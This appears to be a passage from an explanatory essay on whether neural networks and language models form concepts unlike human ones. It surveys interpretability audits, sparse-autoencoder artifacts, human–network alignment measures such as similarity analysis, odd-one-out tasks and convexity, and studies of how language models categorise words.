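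The test material matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A unit's activity in ordinary text may not show much about how it behaves in these cases. The unreadable strings that Duan and colleagues constructed would make a good test.

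If the audits are roughly right despite these doubts, they count against the idea that single units are full of categories people could not understand, but they don't show that the units hold only categories people already use. Cammarata describes one unit that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Most people will recognise the feeling, but few will have thought of it as a category, and there is no noun for it. He suggests describing a unit without using groups of nouns. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he once thought of units as "human-shaped nouns" and now asks what each one lets through and what it keeps out.

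A grouping can be coherent and still look like a jumble. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a unit that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also fit. He concludes that people often call a unit "polysemantic" because they have not yet found a good explanation for it. The fault may lie in the tools or in the explanations built from them, though he also allows that a network may have learned badly.

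Hyperdimensional imagines a unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and then explains that Italy produces all of them. But an ingenious person could probably find something to connect almost any six items, so a link found after the fact is convincing only if it predicts new cases. If the Italian explanation is correct, the unit should respond to Italian spectacles but not to Belgian shotguns.

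### Features that the method creates

Unlike a unit, which is part of the network under study, a sparse autoencoder's feature comes from a second network, so a strange feature may come more from the autoencoder than from the model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early enthusiasm for these features faded by 2024–2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion.

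Even one team using one method can get different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. A feature that doesn't recur may still be real, because each run might pick out a different part of a larger set. But if a bizarre category appears in one run and not the next, the first explanation to consider is the change of seed.

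Feature absorption can produce bizarre categories in a predictable way. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but was not active on "short". A separate feature for "short" represented the initial S instead.

The autoencoder's training explains why. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains both in the amount 1. If the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each direction, the total penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty on each unit of activation. It could instead learn a single feature that points halfway between them. This feature would reconstruct the word just as exactly with an activation of √2, so the penalty would be only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours leaving "short" out of the S feature. That feature then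 represents "words beginning with S, except *short*", which looks like a very odd concept but results from minimising the penalty.

Readable features can be misleading as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can learn this pattern.

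Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial data from features that they had chosen themselves. Autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in these data but recovered only 9% of the true features, so a good reconstruction is no guarantee of the right parts. The researchers then turned to real models and compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the features' directions or activation patterns at random. The random versions scored nearly as well on three common tests:

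| Test | Normal autoencoder | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features predict a labelled property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well editing features changes the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result in the third row is the most awkward for anyone looking for non-human concepts, because editing random features changed the output just as well as editing learned ones. Comparing each intervention with random directions, as Pierucci and colleagues advise, is therefore essential for autoencoder features.

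### Checking 4e:55

These results suggest four checks for any strange category. Unit 4e:55 is a good case to try them on because it has two definite readings. It may detect V shapes, or it may combine cats and cars by accident.

The first check is whether altering the unit changes how the network classifies pictures, and which ones. A researcher could set 4e:55 to zero while InceptionV1 classifies cats, cars, pool tables and bullet trains. If later layers use the unit as a V detector, the network's confidence should fall for all four, and for rounder objects it should change less or rise. If the unit is an accidental mixture, confidence should fall mainly for cats and cars. The effect may be small, as it usually was in the experiments that Freiesleben reviewed, so the researcher would need many pictures and should also remove random directions of the same size for comparison.

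Next, the category should recur when someone retrains the network from different starting weights. The storage scheme in the five-concept example could equally well pair apples with hearts or with pianos. Under superposition, then, cats might share a unit with cars in one run and with teapots in another. If the V reading is right, though, whatever shares a unit with cats should usually be pointed. The hundred or so pose units are encouraging, but they all come from the same network, so they do not replace this test.

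The V reading of 4e:55 should also predict scores better than descriptions of random directions in layer 4e do. To test this, a researcher would collect the pictures that score highest on each random direction and ask people to describe what they have in common. Other people would then use the descriptions to predict the scores of new pictures. If they were right 75% of the time for 4e:55 and 72% for random directions, most of the V reading's success would come from people's skill at finding patterns. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the network, so the test should also measure how often people find an equally good description of a random direction that quickly.

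Last, one description should predict the unit's weak responses as well as its strong ones. The pictures that activate the unit most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample, so the researcher should draw pictures from the whole range of activations and ask people to rate how clearly each contains a V. The ratings should rise steadily with the unit's activation. If many of the weaker responses came from curled-up cats and cars seen from the side, "V shape" would describe only the top of the range. The unit would then have at least three triggers, and the V might explain how cats and cars came to share it.

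## How is agreement with human categories measured?

Researchers can compare a network with people over hundreds or thousands of objects, without naming categories first or examining them one at a time. They only need to know which objects the network and people each treat as similar, or which ones each gets wrong. Representational alignment is the degree to which a network and people treat the same things as similar and different.

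### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis starts with two tables covering the same objects, one for people and one for the network. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe two common ways of filling in the human table in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). People either rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10 or arrange pictures on a screen, with similar objects close together. For the network, researchers record the activation vector *x* for each picture in one layer and calculate a similarity for each pair, such as the cosine:

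cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖)

This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The last step is to correlate the two tables, counting each pair once:

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*n* − *n̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*n* − *n̄*)²)

Here *h* is the human similarity for a pair, *n* is the network's, and the bars stand for averages. Many studies correlate the ranks of the similarities instead, because people and networks use different scales.

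Suppose people pair dogs with wolves and cars with vans, but the network groups pictures by background. It pairs the dog with the car because both are on a street, and the wolf with the van because both are in a forest.

| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Car and van | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wolf and van | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Dog and van | 0.1 | 0.2 |
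| Wolf and car | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The averages are about 0.37 for people and 0.4 for the network. The numerator is −0.32 and the denominator is 0.64, so the correlation is −0.5. A network that paired the dog with the van and the wolf with the car would also score −0.5, so we can tell from the score that the network disagrees with people, but not which grouping it uses.

The result also depends on which layer researchers choose. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that agreement with people peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on pictures with captions. Chance affects the result too. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks of one design all classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of pictures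 correctly, yet the distances between their internal representations of the pictures diverged in the deeper layers. A single network's disagreement with people may therefore be specific to one training run.

### The odd one out

In a triplet task, people see three pictures and choose the one that is least like the other two. The largest collection of these judgements uses pictures from THINGS, an image database. The collection contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, from animals to tools.

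A network can do the same task without any extra training. Researchers calculate the similarity of each pair in the triplet, usually as the dot product *S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. The pair with the highest value belongs together, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. The network's score is

accuracy = triplets where the network and a person choose the same picture / all triplets

Guessing would give about 33% agreement. In the example above, people shown the dog, the wolf and the car would pick the car as the odd one out, while the network would pick the wolf. The four objects form four triplets, and the network's choice differs from people's in all of them.

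People also disagree with one another, so no network could match every answer. Researchers estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how consistently people answer. For THINGS the ceiling is 66.67%, so a network that scores 60% is less than 7 points below it.

### Shared mistakes

Two observers who are both highly accurate will agree on most items even if they work in completely different ways. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore compares observers by error consistency, which measures whether they go wrong on the same items more often than chance predicts. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, independent observers would both be right or both be wrong on this share of items:

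*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If *c*_obs is the share on which they actually agree in this sense, then

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

If two observers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items (0.64 + 0.04). If they actually agree in this sense on 74% of items, κ is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Out of 100 items, each observer gets 20 wrong, and both are wrong on 7 of the same items, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

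Kappa doesn't measure whether two wrong answers match. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry, the item counts as agreement because both are wrong. A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. If a person is right 80% of the time and a network 95%, kappa can't exceed about 0.35, even when the person misses every item that the network misses.

### The same choice for different reasons

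In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind odd-one-out choices. They mainly studied VGG-16, an older image network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They derived 20 million choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. For the human choices, they used the 4.7 million existing answers.

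They then fitted the same kind of model to each set of choices. The model gives every object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and adjusts them until they predict the choices. No number can be negative and most are close to zero, so only a few dimensions describe each object. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters who did not know where each dimension came from classified it as mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly about meaning (such as "food"), mixed or unclear.

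The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, whereas far more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captions.

Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the network's and people's representations using representational similarity analysis. They also matched individual dimensions. The best matches had correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could differ in content. For example, the animal dimension in people was high for animals in general, while its counterpart in the network was very low for some animals and high for some natural objects, cages and mesh. Standard methods of inspecting the network's dimensions had not revealed such differences. The pictures that scored highest on a dimension, and new pictures generated to score even higher, had seemed to fit the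 labels people gave it.

The researchers removed dimensions one at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice in a sample of 10 million triplets, to see which dimensions drove the choices. Dimensions of meaning mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same picture for different reasons, and an accuracy score counts these matches as successes.

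This difference is mostly one of emphasis, as with texture and shape, since people also have the concepts *round* and *green*. The dimension that covers some animals, cages and mesh is a better candidate for a non-human concept. But it comes from a model fitted to the network's choices, so it may combine an animal feature and a mesh feature. The task may also exaggerate the difference, because people who have time to compare objects may think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on visual properties when they simply recognise something.

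### Dogs, fish and lizards

How well networks agree with people also depends on how broad the categories are. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people each judged 330 triplets of photographs. Coarse triplets showed things from three different categories. Fine triplets showed three members of one category, such as three dogs. Boundary triplets showed two members of one category and one of another.

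Five people judged each triplet, and the network had to match the majority. The noise ceiling is the rate at which one person matched the majority of the other four.

| Triplets | Networks before retraining | Noise ceiling | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

Networks can exceed the ceiling because a majority answer is more predictable than one person's. On boundary triplets, the best networks exceeded it without retraining. On coarse triplets, a standard transformer trained to classify photographs scored 36%, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After retraining, it placed them near other animals.

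The retraining had two stages. The researchers first took SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and adjusted its activations to fit the THINGS answers:

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

The adjustment raised the network's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The adjusted network then judged 10 million triplets of other photographs, and several networks were trained to reproduce its judgements, including the uncertainty in them. A penalty kept each network's weights close to their original values.

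The retrained networks also became uncertain about the same coarse triplets as people. The correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The retrained networks classified new pictures better than the original networks in 32 of 40 tests when given one labelled example of each class. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

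The first stage, which multiplies SigLIP's activations by *W* and adds *b*, can stretch, rotate and mix them, but it can't add information about a picture. SigLIP therefore already had much of the information needed to match people's answers, and its low score came largely from how it weighted that information. This makes a low alignment score weak evidence that a network lacks human concepts. A high score after retraining also doesn't show that the network's other concepts are gone, because a concept can survive without affecting these comparisons.

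These measures compare a network with an average of people's judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that those judgements may vary between cultures and individuals, so a network could fail to match the majority and still use a concept that some people have.

### Are the categories convex?

Another test considers the shape of a category. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people's natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have words for and that children learn without much instruction, form convex regions in a space of similarities. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it:

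*z* = *tx* + (1 − *t*)*y* is in the region for every *t* from 0 to 1

The category "red" is convex because any shade between two reds is also red. "Red or green" is not convex, because the line from a red to a green passes through colours that are neither. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) lists two of Gärdenfors's reasons for claiming that human concepts are convex, which are the way people divide up colours and the fact that convex regions are relatively easy to learn.

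Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, turned this idea into two measurements. For the first, they took the activations for two inputs that a network puts in the same class, calculated ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and fed each point through the remaining layers. If the network labels eight of the ten points between two cats as "cat", the score for that pair is 0.8.

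The second measurement allows for curved regions. It links each input to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of inputs between those two that belong to the class. If the path between two cats passes through four other inputs and three of them are cats, the score is 0.75.

The researchers applied both measurements to networks for photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, blood cells and movements recorded by wrist sensors. All scores were well above those for randomly assigned labels, and training a network on a specific task generally raised its scores. The study was published in *Nature Communications*. Lars Kai Hansen, who led it, says in *Peeking inside AI brains* (2025) that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn".

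Tětková and colleagues prove that the classes in a network's last layer are always convex in the straight-line sense, because of how the network turns activations into labels. Measuring convexity is therefore more informative in earlier layers, where it isn't guaranteed. Convexity before task training weakly predicted which classes a network would later recognise well. The correlations were 0.24 for straight lines and 0.22 for paths, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the differences between classes.

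These tests used only classes with human labels, but convexity isn't specific to human concepts. The sweater texture in Freiesleben's example could also form a convex region. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that more convex networks tended to agree better with people's similarity judgements, but making a network more convex had inconsistent effects on agreement. Hernández-Conde disputes that human concepts have to be convex, arguing in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that the requirement causes problems even within Gärdenfors's own theory.

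Convexity might be more useful for telling a coherent category from an accidental mixture. If cats and cars are far apart in a layer, the category "cat or car" has a gap in the middle, as "red or green" does, but "V-shaped" might not have one.

### A missing concept behind a good score

An overall score can hide a complete disagreement about a single concept. Suppose a test has 100 objects and a network has a concept that groups five of them in a way no person would. The 100 objects form 4,950 pairs, and only 10 join two of the five. Of the 161,700 possible triplets, fewer than 1% contain two or more of the five. The network could disagree with people on all of these pairs or triplets and its score would hardly change.

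Average scores also hide how agreement varies between human concepts. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scored networks separately on each of the dimensions behind people's choices in the THINGS data and found that the networks' ranking changed from one dimension to another.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, looked for signs that a list of human concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But on a round Earth, a diver who goes straight down gets closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other, which Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration.

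To detect it, they train two models on the activations of a large network. One is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates a fixed list of human concepts and then uses only those estimates to answer a question. The other is a sparse autoencoder. Both give each concept or feature a direction, so the researchers can measure how similar any two are, from −1 to 1. If *Z* is the similarity between two human concepts, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are their similarities to one of the autoencoder's features, the three are frustrated when

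sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂)

For example, the two polar distances might have a similarity of −0.4 to each other, and similarities of −0.4 and −0.5 to a depth feature. The product of their similarities to the depth feature is +0.2, which conflicts in sign with their negative similarity to each other. The frustration score for two concepts is the size of the largest conflicting product across all features, here 0.2.

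Ordinary similarity often misses such conflicts because it treats all activations as equally important, including those irrelevant to the question. Take two concepts with directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Their cosine is 8/10, or 0.8, so they look alike. If only the first activation affects the answer, however, they push it in opposite directions, and a measure that ignores the second activation gives −1. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight the comparison with a matrix:

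*F* = average of *p*(1 − *p*) *g g*ᵀ

Here *p* is the probability that an ordinary classifier assigns to one of two answers, and *g* lists how quickly its score changes with each activation. The similarity of directions *q* and *d* is *q*ᵀ*Fd* divided by the directions' lengths, also measured with *F*. The average covers only inputs about which the classifier is unsure, because a small change can alter the answer only for those inputs.

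In 50 simulations of each world, the weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth than for the flat one (*p* = 0.005). The unweighted score did not differ significantly between them (*p* = 0.12). In 600 artificial data sets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate, while ordinary classifiers did equally well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them.

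A bottleneck model can still score well without the missing concept. For their artificial data, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(*A*/*B*)

*A* is the strength of the evidence from the known concepts, including indirect evidence about the missing one, and *B* is the strength of everything else that affects the answer. If *A* is 3 and *B* is 1, accuracy is 83%, which is fairly high even though the model lacks a concept it needs.

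They also tested two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using three concepts: positive sentiment, negative sentiment and strong emotion. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strong emotion occurs with both. The other task was telling gulls from terns by white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts fell when the researchers gave the model the third, while the unweighted score did not change.

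The evidence from real data is weak, with a *p*-value of 0.049 in each task. The hidden concepts were also ordinary human ones that the researchers had left out on purpose, so nobody has yet used frustration to find a concept that people lack. Frustration would also miss some gaps. For example, depth causes no conflict on a flat Earth because it is unrelated to both distances, though it could still matter for finding something buried. When there is a conflict, the test points to a feature but doesn't show what it means.

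### Predicting people without working like them

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues dispute the common claim that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. The claim usually rests on evidence that networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and are the best at predicting people's errors and brain signals. Bowers and colleagues object that these comparisons don't test which features produce the good predictions, so a network could predict people's responses while sharing little with human vision. They also argue that networks explain almost none of the findings from psychological experiments.

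The network that sorts by background shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers photograph the dog and the wolf in a forest and the car and the van on a street. The network now pairs the same objects as people do, and the correlation rises from −0.5 to 1, although the network hasn't changed. More photographs wouldn't help if animals were always in forests and vehicles always on streets, so the researchers would have to swap the backgrounds.

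In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) reply that networks do fail many psychological tests, including some on similarity judgements and on how people group the parts of a scene, but that such failures are often temporary, as with the preference for texture over shape. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework that researchers can extend and use to study individual psychological effects. Linsley and Serre (2023) side with the critics and argue that the difference between human and network strategies is growing as networks become more accurate, but they propose ways to build networks that model vision more reliably.

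In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues report that nearly everyone expects networks to have a role in modelling vision, but that people still disagree about how to evaluate networks' resemblance to humans. The first two replies are about what networks may achieve and do not answer the objection to the measurements. The results of Mahner and colleagues support that objection, since VGG-16 often made the same choice as people for different reasons. A network can therefore score highly using a non-human concept that happens to coincide with a human one on the test pictures. Experiments that change one property at a time can distinguish the two concepts, as can metamers, which are different pictures that produce nearly the same activations in a network.

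## Do language models sort words and ideas as people do?

Language models learn from human writing, so we would expect their categories for ordinary words to resemble ours. But they can also use some strings that people find unreadable.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. They see a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a penguin. People also favour a middle level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level. They usually say "dog" rather than "mammal" or "Labrador". People use categories to compress information, but also to explain events, predict what unfamiliar things will do and communicate.

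### Robins and penguins

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people, using data from three classic psychology studies, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. People in those studies rated how well items such as "chair" fit categories such as "furniture". The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. A later version of the paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tests more than 40 models.

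The researchers put each item into a neutral sentence, such as "This is a robin", and recorded a model's activations for the word. A clustering algorithm then sorted the activation vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. Models scored about 0.55 at their best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. BERT-large, an older and much smaller model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60.

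The match on typicality was much weaker. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name (for example, "robin" and "bird"), then correlated the ranking with people's ratings. Most models scored below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer. Typicality scores were also poor when the researchers translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

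The models' activations therefore group robins with penguins but carry little sign that robins are more typical birds. The models may represent typicality better than this suggests, because cosine similarity is a crude measure of it. Two words can have similar vectors for other reasons, such as often appearing in the same sentences.

Shani and colleagues also measured how well each set of categories trades compression against lost meaning. Their score for *n* items is

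*L* = log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *n*_c log₂ *n*_c + β × (1/*n*) Σ ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*_c‖²

Here *n*_c is the number of items in group *c*, *e*ᵢ is an item's vector and *ē*_c is the average vector of its group. The first two terms give the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, which gives 1 bit. With all eight in a single group, knowing the group gives 0 bits. The last term measures how far items lie from their group's average vector, and β, which the researchers set to 1, weights it against the others. A score is low when the groups provide few bits and their items lie close to the average.

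Groups derived from the models' activations scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that support flexible reasoning. But this result follows largely from how the comparison was set up. The formula requires a vector for every item, and the human data contain only ratings, so the vectors have to come from a model. The clustering algorithm chooses groups that are tight in that vector space, whereas Rosch's participants judged the items without using it. The typicality result is better evidence of a difference between models and people.

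### Asking the models to choose

Researchers can also study a model's categories by asking it questions. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the odd-one-out task that people had done with the THINGS objects. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices from each model, then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict them, as Mahner and colleagues did with image networks. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 already known for people.

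Most of the dimensions were easy to name, with labels such as "animals", "food" and "vehicles". When the researchers used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 broad categories, they got 83% right with the dimensions from GPT-3.5, 78% with those from Gemini and 87% with those from people.

Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models. But their threshold is a correlation of only 0.2, at which two dimensions have just 4% of their variation in common. At a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's match a human one.

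The human dimensions without a counterpart in the models include red, white, black and several shapes. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats that did not appear in the human set, though people have these concepts too. Du and colleagues suggest that people treat vegetables as part of a broader food dimension when making their choices, so the models seem to sort objects at a more specific level. If either model used a non-human concept, it would more likely be among the dimensions that were hard to name. GPT-3.5 had six of these and Gemini had nine, but people also had four.

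These results conflict less with those of Shani and colleagues than they seem to. Both studies found that models broadly share people's large categories, but only Shani and colleagues tested typicality. The other study's sets of three objects, drawn at random from 1,854, will seldom show whether a model represents a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

The result may also depend on whether researchers measure similarity from a model's choices or from its activations. Du and colleagues compared the two methods on 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, similarities based on choices correlated at 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for those based on activations. But the activations came only from the part of the model that processes images, whereas the choices came from the whole model. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were almost equal,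 at 0.51 and 0.49.

Context can change the structure found in a model's activations. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that when models had to infer concepts from the prompt's context, their internal representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgements well. A bare sentence such as "This is a robin" may not bring out the same structure.

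In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third. Models with instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) agreed with people significantly more than models without it. Instruction tuning probably teaches a model little about objects such as lions or banjos, so some of the untuned models may have scored poorly because of how they handled the question.

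### What comes to mind for "art"

Abstract words such as "justice" are a harder test than words for objects, because there is nothing to point to. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychology experiments in which people list whatever comes to mind for an abstract word. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. The researchers gave the same instructions to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

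The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, which in the first experiment were sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. They calculated each category's share of the answers to each word. Then, for each category, they correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, and averaged the four correlations. In a third experiment, models rated how strongly they related a noun to each of 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, instead of listing answers.

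| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| List four properties of each of 293 words | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties of each of 236 words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, models listed more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. In both listing experiments, the models resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when they came from different companies. Larger models were reliably better at rating, but not at listing.

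The figures in the last column compare group averages, so one person's answers would also fall short of them. In the first experiment, the human data were for German words and the models answered in English, which may have widened the gap. The gap was similar in the second experiment, which used different words and categories. A language model sorted the answers, but sorting some of them by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

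The models do much better when asked for ratings, so they seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but do not use it as people do when listing properties freely. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in two Gemma models that track the rated dimensions. For example, amplifying a feature linked to social content made the model list more social properties. The listing experiments therefore show that models and people differ in which properties come up first, but not that the models group ideas in a new way.

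Sensory knowledge is a partial exception. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on properties that do not depend on the senses or movement, but less well on those that do. This gap remains when researchers ask about the properties directly.

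### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model might also be able to define a human concept without applying it properly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show whether a person understands a concept.

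They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct interpretation *f*\*. Suppose *S* is a set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation would all answer correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of legend, if

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

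For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

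Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would define a concept correctly and then fail to use it as the models did. They base this on examples of the models' failures and did not give people the same tasks. Some people can define iambic pentameter and still write lines that don't scan. The failure rates show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, but they are weaker evidence that the errors are non-human.

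The models' errors could come from a consistent but incorrect idea of a concept, or from conflicting ideas of it. To tell which, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether each one was an example. The disagreement score is 0 if a model always agrees with itself and 1 if it agrees no more often than chance.

GPT-4o scored 0.64, so many of its errors probably don't follow from any single idea of the concept. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 despite getting 39% of the production tasks wrong. It was consistent about its own examples, as we would expect if it had a stable but different version of some concepts. We can't tell from the scores what those versions are.

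### Yellow shovels

If a model's answers are unreliable, its internal features might give a clearer picture. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the tests of Shani and colleagues with sparse autoencoder features. They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their active features:

overlap = features active for both words / features active for either word

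If "robin" activates 50 features, "bird" activates 60 and they share 22, the overlap is 22 out of 88 distinct features, or 0.25. In many of the settings tested, this measure matched human categories slightly less well than the raw activations did. Its correlation with typicality was close to zero for most categories.

The researchers then changed the meaning of a phrase slightly, for example from "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel", and compared the features active on the word "shovel". Between 20% and 60% of the original features typically switched off, and the share grew as the researchers added more adjectives. They had expected the original features to stay active and features for "yellow" to become active too, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

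This might mean that the model has no stable concept of a shovel, but the count exaggerates the change because it treats each feature as either on or off. A feature that falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost. Bolik and colleagues looked at lost features that had been active in earlier layers of a small Gemma model. About 80% of them were close to zero on the noun itself, and few were strongly negative. Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations of single units have little effect on a model's output, and the same may be true of these features.

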